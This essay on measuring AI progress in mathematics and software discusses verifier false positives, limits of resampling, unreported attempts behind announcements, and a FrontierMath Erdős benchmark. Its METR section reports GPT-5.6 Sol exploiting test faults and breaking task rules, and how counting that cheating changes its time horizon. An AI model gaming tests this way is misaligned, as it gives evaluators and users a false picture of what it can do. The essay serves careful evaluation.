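The success rate would be 78% if a task counted as solved when any of 50 attempts was correct. A user who receives only the submitted result would get a correct one 54% of the time.

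Real attempts aren't independent. Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeds on average in 27% of its attempts at a problem from MATH, a set of competition questions. If every problem were equally hard, the model would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. Iyengar puts the real figure at 61%, which is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Verifiers also tend to repeat their errors on the same tasks. Suppose the average false positive rate is 1%, but all the false positives fall on one tenth of the tasks, where the rate is 10%. After 50 failed attempts at one of those tasks, the chance that the verifier has accepted at least one is over 99%. The average across all tasks is only about 10%, compared with 39% if every task had a 1% rate.

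Asking several judges to vote doesn't necessarily help. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers in one set were accepted by at least six of eight model judges. A majority vote makes accepted results less likely to be correct if it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. This happened with real judges on the maths problems in MATH-500 but not on the science questions in GPQA.

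Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had already shown that false positives limit what retrying can achieve. They used the ordinary tests of HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, as the verifier, and a larger set of hidden tests to judge whether programs were correct. Programs that passed the ordinary tests were more likely to fail the hidden ones if weaker models had written them. Many weak models therefore couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however often they tried.

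They also considered the harm a wrong program does to the user. Even if computing were free, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because the tasks that needed many attempts were harder and more likely to produce false positives. For some weak models, the best number was zero when the harm from a wrong program outweighed the benefit of a correct one. The models in the study are old, but the limit on useful attempts applies to any agent whose verifier has false positives.

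Retrying works best with formal proofs, because the checker almost never accepts an invalid one. If an agent fails 49 times and the checker accepts its 50th attempt, the earlier failures give little reason to doubt the proof. They still matter for measuring progress, because they raise the cost of running the agent and lower its success rate.

### Announcements without a denominator

Companies often announce what their models have solved without saying how many problems the models attempted. Suppose a system tries 1,000 problems and solves none of them. A verifier with a 1% false positive rate will still accept about ten of its answers. Even if all ten were correct, readers would need the number of attempts to know whether the system solved 10 out of 12 problems or 10 out of 1,000.

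Tao (2026) criticises most of the public evidence in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on Tao's lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, because only successes get announced. The announcements also frequently leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost, how much people helped, and how much of the solution was already in the literature. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) quotes Tao's description of "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

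In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, claimed in a post he later deleted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, objected that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that contained the solutions.

Finding a forgotten paper is useful, but it isn't the same as solving the problem. Someone had to search the literature to expose this mistake, because a proof checker accepts any valid proof, old or new.

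The same questions apply to larger announcements. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes mathematicians as still trying to digest OpenAI's October release of 722 papers on 372 open problems. Calculating a success rate would also require knowing how many problems the model attempted and how many of the 372 solutions are correct.

Even the number of problems resolved can be ambiguous. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project that ran an agent on 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. The nine came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved.

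### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős to avoid most of these faults. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems still open on his website, looking for conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, without human help and with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Comparator checked the Lean proofs.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra was the only model to solve any of the 68. It solved 2, or 3%, while GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. At $300 per attempt, Astra cost about $10,000 per solution, including failed attempts.

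OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices when the runs took place, so the harness calculated its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Astra's real prices were about twice as high, and its failed attempts had actually cost $545–572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and excluded a third solution because, at $405, it was over budget. This correction is imperfect because the model had planned its work around the wrong budget.

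They also gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets. Across all its attempts, Astra resolved five of the 68 conjectures for a total of more than $220,000, or over $44,000 per solution. An announcement that Astra had solved five open Erdős problems would be true but would give a very different impression from "2 of 68 at $300 each".

Two successes are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Allowing only for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%, and a model that scored zero could have a true rate of up to about 4%. But the extra attempts make Astra's result more convincing, since it resolved one of its two conjectures in all six attempts and the other in all four.

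The success rate also depends heavily on the choice of problems. Claude Fable 5 resolved none of the 68 Erdős conjectures, but it resolved 44 of 100 conjectures from Adamczewski's earlier benchmark, *OEIS Open*, with a smaller budget of $200 per conjecture. Most of the *OEIS Open* conjectures had probably received little attention from mathematicians. Neither set is a random sample of open problems, so neither figure can be used as the share of them that the model can solve.

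*OEIS Open* also shows why a cost per solution should include the failures. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of the full set of 492 conjectures, spending an average of $10 on each. If each of the other 345 attempts used its full $50 budget, the cost was about $127 per solution. The success rate also rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending.

A model can't copy a complete published solution to an open problem, but its solution may still contain no new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small change to a known method may solve even a famous problem, and that experts may need time to recognise this. Once a solution is published, later models may learn it in training, so a fair comparison has to leave out any conjecture resolved before a model's training data ended.

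### One model, three time horizons

The treatment of cheating can change a result more than any of these choices. METR measures progress with a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model exploited faults in the tests or broke the task's rules more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. The same set of runs gave three results:

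| How METR counted a run with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as failure is safer, although the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for this estimate.

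A chart that showed only the last result would suggest a huge jump in ability. METR believes there was no such jump, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend put the model close to the existing state of the art. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.)

### What a progress report should state

1. The success condition, and the versions of the tasks, harness and verifier.
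2. The full set of tasks attempted, who chose it, and whether they chose it before seeing any results.
3. The number of attempts per task, and how the system chose which result to submit.
4. The budget per attempt, the total cost including failures, and any human help.
5. The raw success rate, the verifier's two error rates for each model, and the number of labels behind them. Any corrected rate needs a range.
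6. How many runs involved cheating, and the score under each way of counting them.
7. For a claim of a new discovery, who searched for earlier solutions and where they looked.
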